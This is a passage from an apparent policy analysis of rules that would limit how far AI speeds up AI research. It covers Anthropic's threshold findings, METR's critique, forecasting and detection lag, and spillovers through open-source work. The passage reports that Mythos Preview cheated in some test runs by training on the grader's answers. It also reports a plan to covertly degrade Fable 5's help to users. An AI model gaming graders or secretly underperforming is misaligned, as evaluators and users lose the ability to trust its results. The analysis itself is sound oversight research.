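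An external tester gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports an estimate that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find, test and implement those insights. The problem was unusually well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback. The model also drew overconfident conclusions and tested its hypotheses too little.

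### The judgment behind the finding

Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, separate from these four, was that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, reached this view by talking to employees and observing their work.

Formal tests could no longer settle the question. Mythos Preview exceeded the best human results on almost every task in the suite. In one test, it made a program about 400 times as fast, where Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work. It cheated in some runs, once by training a forecasting model on the answers the grader would use. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

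Anthropic published examples of the model's weaknesses in everyday work. In one, a user asked whether a programming interface accepted two messages in a row from the same person. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations, although a single test would have answered the question. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. These are serious faults in a researcher, but Anthropic chose the examples to show the model's limits, so they don't show how often such faults occur.

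A company also doesn't need to replace its researchers to double its pace. Anthropic thinks narrower abilities are unlikely to have this effect, because many talented people and a lot of compute are already devoted to improving its models. It expects that any specialised skill powerful enough to do so would be obvious to staff. That may be true of a single spectacular skill, but a modest speedup on nearly every task would be much easier to miss.

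### METR's review of the February report

METR raised the same objection about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low", arguing that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate the work fully. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The review does not cover Mythos Preview.

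METR pointed out that progress could speed up massively if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. It also criticised Anthropic's main source of evidence, a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

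Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results toward lower risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

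The survey on Mythos Preview suggests that such polls are not very sensitive. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. That is five of 18, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-ups, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview answers without following them up, but said it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

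METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely because of evidence from outside the report. The public had been using the model for months, and no one had credibly reported that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR had also tested it. Outsiders had much less experience with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had made it available only to selected partners.

For future reports, METR recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and more precise answers. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which could give earlier warning. METR's own review was not fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants this power limited in future to redacting sensitive information.

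### Later models and the same index

Anthropic has since applied the threshold to several more models. The table shows their AECI scores, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is fixed at 130. Anthropic recalculates the whole index with each release, so scores from different reports are not exactly comparable.

| Model | Index score (95 percent range) | Position relative to the trend before Mythos Preview |
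|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 161, read off a chart | 5.8 points above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | 1.0 point above, within the error bars |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Above by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above |

Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether the acceleration would continue, because it was the next model to advance the company's frontier. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and argued that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. The reasoning is sound, because a constant lead over the trend means the pace has returned to normal after a one-off jump. But the measurement is too imprecise to prove that this happened. Over three months, a doubled pace would add only 3.4 points more than the old pace, while the uncertainty range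 for Mythos 5 is about 8 points wide. Anthropic reported that METR's tests were consistent with its finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

In July, Opus 5 became the first model of its class to score above the trend, after Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had stayed on it. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not interpret the score as a further acceleration. It also cited internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use AI. These showed a meaningful speedup, mostly in engineering rather than research judgment, but not a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Anthropic publishes little about these measures for competitive reasons.

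### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered its models up to mid-July and rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as the same rating as before, held with noticeably less conviction. However, the summary of the February report had said "very low". Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not think the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The public version of the report is redacted, so outsiders have only part of the evidence behind that judgment.

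The report introduced a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, gives scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which makes that model's score artificially low, so Mythos 5 is the fairer comparison for Model 2.

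Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on the AECI, little more than a month of progress at the old rate. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own work and gave it fewer general skills. If so, this is a real case of a general index largely missing a gain in research ability. Anthropic does not plan to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the public can't test the system that may be contributing most to the company's research.

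In the report, Anthropic described its threshold as "a potential early warning" of a much greater danger, in which AI multiplies the effective scale of development by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. But at the 35-fold annual growth behind the company's old threshold, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, for an increase of about 1,200-fold. By that measure, the company would already be at the lower end of the dangerous range when the warning came.

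When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it still found that the threshold had not been crossed. It gave the same two reasons as for Mythos 5, that it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 the day before it declared the threshold met based on future models.

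## Forecasting a jump before training and detecting it afterwards

A rule can apply to models that already exist or, as in Anthropic's November declaration, to future models. If the rule takes effect only after the gain has occurred, the new model already exists, and the developer's staff may have used it for months. Applying it earlier requires forecasting both the size of the gain and how much of it AI will have caused.

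### From small runs to full size

Before a large training run, a developer can test an AI-proposed change on small models. The developer trains models of several sizes with and without the change, fits a scaling law (a curve relating loss to compute) to each version, and extends both curves to the scale of the planned run. The gap between the curves gives the predicted saving in compute, and a further calculation converts the predicted loss into predicted abilities. In one way this is easier than judging a finished model, because the AI-proposed change is the only difference between the two versions. But much of AI's help, such as faster debugging, leaves the training method unchanged, so this test doesn't measure it.

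Small models are very sensitive to their training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64, one appeared but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Such a search is feasible, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But a developer that tunes the new method more carefully than the old one will overestimate the gain.

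The speedup from a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, can depend on tuning and model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that fair tuning removed most of the newer ones' reported advantage over the standard one. The remaining advantage shrank as models grew, to a 1.1-fold speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a speedup of about 1.4-fold from three newer optimizers at up to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. In *Adaptive Memory Momentum via a Model-Based Framework for Deep Learning Optimization* (2025), the speedup from another optimizer grew with model size, from 1.11-fold at 20 million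 parameters to 1.54-fold at a billion.

Suppose AI proposes five changes that each improve efficiency 1.4-fold in small runs. A developer who assumes the gains multiply will forecast a 5.4-fold improvement, or nearly six months of progress at the 35-fold annual growth behind Anthropic's old threshold. If each change gives only a 1.1-fold gain at full size, the total is 1.6-fold, or less than two months of progress. If each gives 1.54-fold, the total is 8.7-fold, or more than seven months. The gains may not multiply at all, as Gundlach and colleagues found with past improvements.

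Extending the curves adds more error. The scaling laws in *Small-Scale Experiments* held up over roughly a tenfold increase in model size, but beyond that, small differences in the data produced very different forecasts. Much of this error comes from estimating *L*₀, the loss that no model can get below, because small models' losses are too far above it for researchers to estimate it well. The paper compares two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. When the researchers estimated *L*₀ separately for each design, one seemed likely to overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested, but when they used the same small runs and assumed that *L*₀ was equal for both, it stayed behind.

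### From loss to abilities

A regulator couldn't tell from even a perfect forecast of a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, it jumped suddenly, got worse as models improved, or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still described reliable prediction of downstream performance as a challenge.

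Predictions are more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. Small runs can therefore show that an AI-proposed optimizer or network design is a real improvement, though not exactly which abilities will improve. When the data changes, equal loss no longer reliably indicates similar abilities. This is a serious limitation because AI already helps prepare the leading developers' training data.

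Average performance over many tasks may be easier to forecast than performance on any single task, since capability indices have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute. This is more useful for a rule about the overall pace of progress than for a cap on a particular dangerous ability. But extending the past trend forecasts only ordinary progress, and the threshold is meant to catch departures from it.

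### How late the evidence arrives

The alternative is to wait and measure. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that its indicators for the threshold lag and that it would "have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration". Part of the delay comes from the release schedule. If it takes three or four new models, released three months apart, to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-off jump, the answer takes nine months to a year.

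The scores also change in the meantime. When Anthropic recalculated its capability index for Mythos 5.1, the score of Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5. The drop is well within the error bars but equals about seven weeks of progress at the old rate.

In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that the jump to Mythos Preview was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. If METR's later estimate that the pace of progress has nearly doubled since October 2025 is right, Anthropic had been moving faster for about a year before an outsider measured it, and in that year made nearly as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace.

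Reporting schedules add to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Because the August report's coverage ended in mid-July, a change just after that might not appear in a risk report for four to seven months, although a system card could mention it sooner.

Leading indicators measure things that should change before the pace of progress does. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that developers track software progress, which they can observe in experiments before they train a large model. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026.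 That is a 17-fold increase, but Anthropic judged that AI had less than doubled its overall pace of progress. Such a test can therefore warn of a change, but it is a poor guide to how close the threshold is.

These tests also become less useful over time, and Anthropic didn't run its older automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a contest to train a small language model quickly, the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, though it noted that Anthropic might have trained the model for similar tasks. On tests that needed more judgment, the model was still below expert level, and METR suspected that it could not drastically accelerate research. In September, an assessor would have warned of a jump based on the contest alone, but not based on the tests of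 judgment alone.

### Six months at five times the pace

The faster progress is, the more of it happens during a delay in detection. The lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to produce improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, the developer makes 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone can confirm the crossing. At four weeks per generation, the example OpenAI gives, six months is enough for six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3.

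| Time needed to confirm | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at five times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months' worth | 15 months' worth |
| 6 months | 12 months' worth | 30 months' worth |
| 9 months | 18 months' worth | 45 months' worth |

The table assumes that the pace jumps to its new level and stays there. If the pace kept doubling every three months after reaching five times the old level, the six months would produce about as much progress as 65 months at the old pace, and the pace at the end would be 20 times the old one. If the pace rose gradually to five times the old level, there would also be extra progress before the six months began.

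*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, makes the same calculation and rounds the 30 months up to about three years. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months". The critic thinks OpenAI's leading indicator, an AI agent better than human research scientists, would come too late to be useful. The critic adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

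The critic proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50 percent time horizon has passed two months. A good researcher working without AI might need roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critic concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The critic expected models to reach it in about two years, but METR's November results suggest it will take less time. If two months means about 330 working hours, getting there from 27 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current rate.

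This trigger is a cap on capability, so it doesn't require an estimate of AI's share or months of sustained acceleration. But it would be hard to measure, because METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person two months, and it already had too few long tasks to measure recent models precisely. If METR's estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, the halt would come more than four months too early or too late.

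### What a lagging indicator is good for

OpenAI's policy depends less on the lagging indicator than the critique implies. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a system looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. But it gives no method for making these forecasts, so an outsider couldn't easily show that it should have acted sooner.

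A lagging indicator is also worth keeping because it measures faster progress directly, so it can catch an acceleration that comes from a skill nobody thought to test. A company will also find it harder to dismiss a measured speedup than a forecast, which matters when the consequence is a halt. A forecast can also predict an acceleration that doesn't happen. If a rule had stopped Anthropic in April 2026 because of the jump to Mythos Preview, and the company's September interpretation was right, the halt would have been a response to a one-off gain that came mostly from people.

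Later results are also the only way to learn which early warnings were reliable. A lagging indicator is therefore a sensible backstop, but relying on it alone is a bad idea at five times the old pace.

### Models that outsiders never see

The delay before a model is assessed should be counted from when the developer's staff begin using it, even if the public never can. Axios reports that Anthropic uses its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, all of which can help build later models. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. If a developer used such a model for four months before anyone assessed it, and was progressing at five times its old pace, it would make what used to be 20 months of progress before the assessment.

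Public scores can be especially misleading when a developer holds models back for safety reasons. After Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, an index of public models could show the company's progress levelling off even if its internal models kept improving.

Anthropic reviews models before its staff use them widely. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model. As a precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. OpenAI also applies its framework to significant agents that it uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. Developers can't fully test every experimental variant, so a rule might require a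 full assessment only once a model does more than a set share of the research.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

A rule can combine early and late evidence by attaching lighter duties to an early warning and stricter ones to a confirmed crossing. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's doubling both work partly this way. But the warning has to leave enough time to prepare. If the pace of progress doubles every three months, it rises from twice to five times the old pace in four months. A regulator that needs six months to confirm the twofold level would confirm it after the developer had passed the fivefold level.

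A provisional limit avoids some of this delay because it applies while testing continues. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model and slowed the model's release as a result. Anthropic's 2025 policy took a similar approach to its security levels, with the company strengthening a model's safeguards while running further tests to check whether the model needed even stronger ones.

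The same approach could apply to the pace of progress. Suppose a developer's pace jumps to five times the old level, and after one month the early evidence triggers a temporary limit of twice the old pace. Testing takes another five months. Over the six months, the developer makes 5 + 10 = 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace, instead of 30. If the early evidence was a measurement error and the pace had never changed, the limit doesn't slow the developer at all. If the developer had in fact tripled its pace just by buying chips, it loses five months' worth of progress at the old pace.

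People can then argue about what caused the jump while the limit is already in force. The developer would need a practical way to slow down, such as using fewer chips for experiments. The rule would also need to state what evidence is enough to lift the limit, because otherwise an unresolved dispute about the cause could keep it in place indefinitely.

In staged training, the developer records its forecast in advance, pauses the run after, say, 10 and 30 percent of the planned compute, and compares the results with the forecast. If the model is much better than expected, the developer investigates before using the remaining compute. OpenAI already allows for testing a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

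Tests of partly trained models can be misleading, however. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the ranking of optimizers often changes over a full run. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, gradually reducing the size of the training steps cut the scaling law's prediction error by 98 percent. Each time it pauses training, a developer could therefore copy the model, finish training the copy with a short phase of shrinking steps, and test the copy. It would need separate checks during reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't show the effects of that stage.

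## AI-assisted work that reaches developers through public research

A developer that banned AI from its own research would still benefit from AI's work. Its engineers would read papers whose experiments AI agents had run, install open-source libraries that agents had helped write, and copy training recipes that agents had tuned. It would also buy chips from companies whose staff use AI. The developer's records would show no AI research assistance, so any resulting gains would look like human progress.

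### Faster software for everyone

SGLang is a free program for running language models efficiently. Developers use such programs to serve customers and to generate the huge numbers of task attempts that reinforcement learning requires. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) lists changes that coding agents helped to make. One let a Qwen model handle 71 percent more requests per second on a particular set of Nvidia chips. If generating attempts takes half of a developer's reinforcement-learning time, a speedup of that size would shorten the whole stage by 21 percent, and the developer would only have to install the update. Most of the listed gains are smaller, however, and apply to particular models and chips.

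Kernels also reach developers this way. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a University of Washington team won first place in one category of a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys 2026 conference with entries written entirely by coding agents. Methods from KDA, a project that LMSYS describes as the contest's winning solution, have since led to three changes in SGLang.

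Agents also speed up the copying. In one SGLang workflow, agents compare SGLang with rival open-source programs on the same model and chips. If SGLang is more than 1 percent slower, they look for the cause, using a catalogue of techniques from SGLang, its rivals and shared kernel libraries. An improvement to one program can therefore reach the others without anyone reading about it.

### Training recipes that others build on

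Fortune (2026) reported in March that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had left an agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster. Karpathy called the system autoresearch. In *AutoScientists* (2026), another team started from the public autoresearch code and used nine agents to find seven further improvements. Anyone can reproduce the result with the original code and one extra script.

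Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a public project for training small models cheaply, keeps its reference recipe in a single script and borrows many ideas from an earlier project. Anyone who runs the script gets the accumulated improvements, whether a person or an AI found them. Contributors must declare substantial AI-written parts that they didn't write themselves or don't fully understand. These declarations help reviewers find risky code but would be a poor measure of AI's contribution.

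Agents have also produced larger gains in published research. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents raised a small nanochat model's benchmark score by 39 percent, mainly by making each training step faster and using the time saved to train on more text. In *Athanor* (2026), agents post-trained a base model and matched the version its vendor had released. They used public data, much of which stronger models had helped generate, so AI had contributed before the agents started. Both papers used small models, and gains found in small models often shrink in larger ones.

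### How much public code comes from AI

Estimates of AI's presence in public code range from about 5 percent to more than 70 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, searched the code behind the most widely used open-source packages for explicit statements that AI had helped. The share of commits with such a statement rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. These figures are minimums, since many people don't declare their use of AI. Amplifying (2026) found signs of coding agents in 17.8 percent of 1,990 recent pull requests (proposed code changes) from across GitHub, as of December 1.

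Counting whole projects gives much higher figures. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, found traces of coding agents in 72 to 76 percent of active GitHub projects created since late August 2025, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older ones. A single file of instructions for an agent is enough for a project to count, so these figures don't measure how much of the code AI wrote. AI tools, especially agents, were by far the most common subject of the new projects. Nine of the 16 new projects from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, contained files associated with coding agents, but these are software projects and don't show whether Nvidia uses agents to design its chips.

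Researchers can also estimate AI use from the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on 80 million commits. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports their estimate that AI wrote 29 to 30 percent of the functions from American contributors by the end of 2024. The share was this high before coding agents became common, which suggests that counts of declared use miss a great deal.

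Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured part of the gap. They found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude Code's own account, but 850,157, about 30 times as many, when they added other signs, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. That total still leaves out AI-assisted commits that left no trace of AI. Robbes and colleagues suspect there are many of these, because commits that appeared to be human added a median of 29 lines in new projects and only 10 in older ones.

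The same problem affects the software that AI developers share. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, studied SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. In vLLM, the number of accepted changes per month rose from 38 in 2023 to an average of 797 from January 2025 to June 2026. Bot accounts made fewer than 0.2 percent of the changes, and Li and colleagues conclude that people drove the growth. But an agent's code counts as human work if a person submits it under their own name, and they acknowledge that the projects' records can't show how much of the code AI wrote.

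Machine-learning papers are even harder to count. A note that the authors used AI could mean that a model corrected their English or that it found the main result. The papers on agent-run research show that models sometimes find the main result, but not how often.

### How fast ideas spread

Ideas can spread within days when the code is public and easy to test. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents competed for about two weeks in a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60, mostly by combining methods that people had published. During those weeks, human contestants overtook the agents, which then used the new human methods to regain the lead. The agents couldn't improve on the baseline when the company required them to produce original ideas.

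Ideas take longer to reach a leading model. People invented an optimizer called Muon for an earlier version of the contest in 2024, and within a year the Chinese developer Moonshot had used it to train its large model Kimi K2. Delays between the most secretive companies are harder to measure. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic's late start on reasoning models, that idea took about a year to have its full effect at a second company. These cases are too few to give a reliable average, but they suggest that when a rule measures progress over a year, a good deal of that progress is likely to come from borrowed ideas.

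### Ten developers and ten improvements

Suppose ten developers each use AI to find one improvement per quarter that makes training 3 percent more efficient. They all publish their improvements and adopt the other nine. If the gains multiply, each developer's efficiency rises by a factor of

1.03¹⁰ = 1.34,

or 34 percent per quarter. But a count of in-house AI help shows only 3 percent. After a year, training is 3.3 times as efficient, while each developer's own count shows a gain of 13 percent. If a rule let AI contribute at most 10 percent per quarter, all ten developers would comply.

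The other nine improvements would still raise each developer's capability scores, but an assessor who counted only AI's help inside the company would credit them to people. Anthropic could make this error, because the internal measures it describes in the system card for Mythos 5 cover how much AI speeds up "our own research and engineering" and leave out AI's help to the outsiders whose work Anthropic uses.

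In-house counts can also be too high. If all ten developers found the same 3 percent improvement, their counts would add up to 30 percent, although the field had gained only 3 percent. Any one of them could have stopped using AI and copied the improvement from another.

### When the control group gets the treatment

If an eleventh developer uses no AI but adopts all ten published improvements, its efficiency also rises by 34 percent per quarter. A regulator who compared this developer with the other ten would conclude that AI research assistance had no effect, even though AI had found every improvement.

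A delay doesn't solve the problem, because if the eleventh developer takes three months to adopt each improvement, it stays one quarter behind but progresses at the same rate. The comparison would detect AI's effect only if developers kept some improvements secret. If each of the ten also kept a second 3 percent improvement secret, its efficiency would rise by 38 percent per quarter instead of 34. The regulator would then measure only the secret 3 percent and miss AI's contribution to the shared improvements.

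Vaccine researchers face a similar problem, because vaccinated people also protect their unvaccinated neighbours. Researchers can get around this by comparing vaccinated towns with unvaccinated ones. But AI developers all draw on the same papers and software, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison group. A regulator could compare the whole field with its own past, but that baseline would become outdated like any other fixed baseline.

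### Which contributions to count

A rule could count only in-house help, trace AI's contributions through everything a developer uses, exempt published work, or compare the whole field with a single baseline. The table shows the quarterly gain from AI that each rule would record in the example, assuming that AI found all the improvements and that the developers shared them all.

| Rule | Each of the ten developers | The developer that uses no AI |
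|---|---|---|
| Count in-house help only | 3% | 0% |
| Trace contributions perfectly | 34% | 34% |
| Trace contributions, but detect only one in 30 from outside | 4% | 1% |
| Exempt published work | 0% | 0% |
| One baseline for the whole field | 34% | 34% |

Counting only in-house AI help is the most practical way to assign responsibility, because a developer can control and record its own use of AI. But a company could exploit an obvious loophole by paying a separate institute to run the agents, then adopting the improvements the institute published.

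Evidence from public code suggests that developers couldn't trace contributions well enough to close the loophole. A developer would have to find out how thousands of strangers wrote the software it uses, including people who had switched off their agents' labels. It would also have to divide credit for work like the contest record, where people and agents kept building on one another's methods. A cut-off for small shares, as in trade law, would reduce the paperwork but could exclude most of the gain in the example, where no single contribution exceeds 3 percent.

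There are reasonable arguments for exempting published work. It would protect open research, and an improvement that everyone can use doesn't give one company a secret lead. But AI-assisted improvements can feed back into further AI research whether they are published or secret. A developer could also exempt its own AI-assisted work by publishing it, which would help its competitors speed up too.

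A single baseline for the field captures the whole gain without requiring anyone to trace its source. But as with Anthropic's 2025 threshold, a careful developer could face restrictions because of what others did. Someone would also still have to estimate AI's share of the field's progress. This kind of baseline is better for triggering measures that apply to everyone, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, than for penalising one company. Lawmakers could use it to decide when restrictions are needed, and use in-house counts to decide what each developer has to do.

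### Limiting what a model will help with

A company that sells AI models can also try to limit the assistance itself. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by restricting its help with building frontier language models, including pretraining software, systems for training across many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models posed similar risks but might have weaker safeguards.

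At first, Anthropic planned to hide these limits from users. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that researchers outside the leading companies could no longer trust the best available model. He thought the policy had more to do with protecting Anthropic's market position than with safety, and asked why the company hadn't used a visible restriction.

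Within two days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible but kept them in place. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Under the revised policy, Anthropic's apps pass restricted requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback model.

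With this approach, Anthropic only has to recognise what a request is about, so nobody needs to estimate what would have happened without AI. Anthropic acknowledged, though, that its detection still needed to become more precise. The limits also cover only one company's model, and the fallback is still a strong research assistant. The University of Washington team's agents had used the older Opus 4.7, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to write the prize-winning kernels. Anthropic also designed the limits to leave most AI research unaffected, so other developers can still benefit from work that Fable 5 helps outsiders publish.

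The limits don't restrict Anthropic's own use of its models either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had instead proposed that the company with the top-ranked model stop using it for frontier AI development, while everyone else could use it freely. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a competitor could use the top model to build a better one. The company that had stopped using its model would also keep improving, because it could adopt whatever the others published.

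## Rules of origin as a model for counting AI's share

A car built in Mexico may contain Japanese steel, a Canadian gearbox and Chinese chips, but customs officers must assign it a single country of origin to charge the right duty. They use rules of origin, several of which set a threshold on one contributor's share of a joint product. This makes them the closest existing equivalent to a limit on AI's share of a new model. In 2025, importers used such rules to claim lower duties on $70.1 billion of car parts from Canada and Mexico, according to the US Trade Representative's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026).

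### How customs officers decide

Under the substantial transformation test, a product comes from the last country where work on it produced a new article with a different name, character or use. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that corks imported from Spain did not become an American product when a brewer cleaned and treated them for its beer bottles, because they were still corks. Applying the test takes judgment but no arithmetic, and the whole product is attributed to one country.

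A change of tariff classification is easier to check. Every traded good has a number in an international list, where ball bearings come under heading 84.82 and car parts under 87.08. Under the old North American Free Trade Agreement, a product made with foreign materials could qualify if each material underwent "an applicable change in tariff classification" (*NAFTA Chapter Four Rules of Origin*). If the rule required a change of heading, a Mexican factory could meet it by building imported bearings into a wheel hub, but not by only drilling holes in an imported hub, because the hub was already classified as a car part.

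The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, kept this approach. Its rules for individual products also use regional value content, as White & Case (2019), a law firm, explains. The Government of Canada's *CCRFTA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2002), for a trade agreement with Costa Rica, give the usual formula:

regional value content = (*V* − *N*) / *V* × 100.

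*V* is the value of the product and *N* is the value of the materials from outside the region. Suppose a wheel hub sells for $100 and contains $40 of imported bearings and steel. Its regional value content is (100 − 40) / 100, or 60 percent. A factory can sometimes use its net cost instead of the price. Net cost leaves out profit and, under USTR regulations, costs such as marketing, royalties and shipping. If the net cost is $80, the same hub has a regional value content of 50 percent.

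Car parts have their own minimums, but the usual ones for manufactured goods are 60 percent by price and 50 percent by net cost, according to a guide from the vendor Tandom. The hub would barely meet both. If a stronger yen added a dollar to the cost of the bearings and the selling price stayed the same, the hub would fail both, even though the factory had changed nothing.

### One car with two answers

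To enter duty-free under the USMCA, a passenger car needs a regional value content of 75 percent, up from 62.5 percent under NAFTA. Its core parts, such as the engine, gearbox and steering, must also qualify as North American. The carmaker may treat them all as a single part, so a gearbox with too much foreign material can qualify if the other core parts have enough North American content to offset it.

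Mexico and Canada argued that once the core parts qualify, their full value, including any foreign material inside them, counts as North American when the carmaker calculates the figure for the whole car. Trade lawyers call this roll-up, or absorption. The United States argued in USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States of America* (2022) that the requirements for core parts and for the whole car were separate and needed separate calculations.

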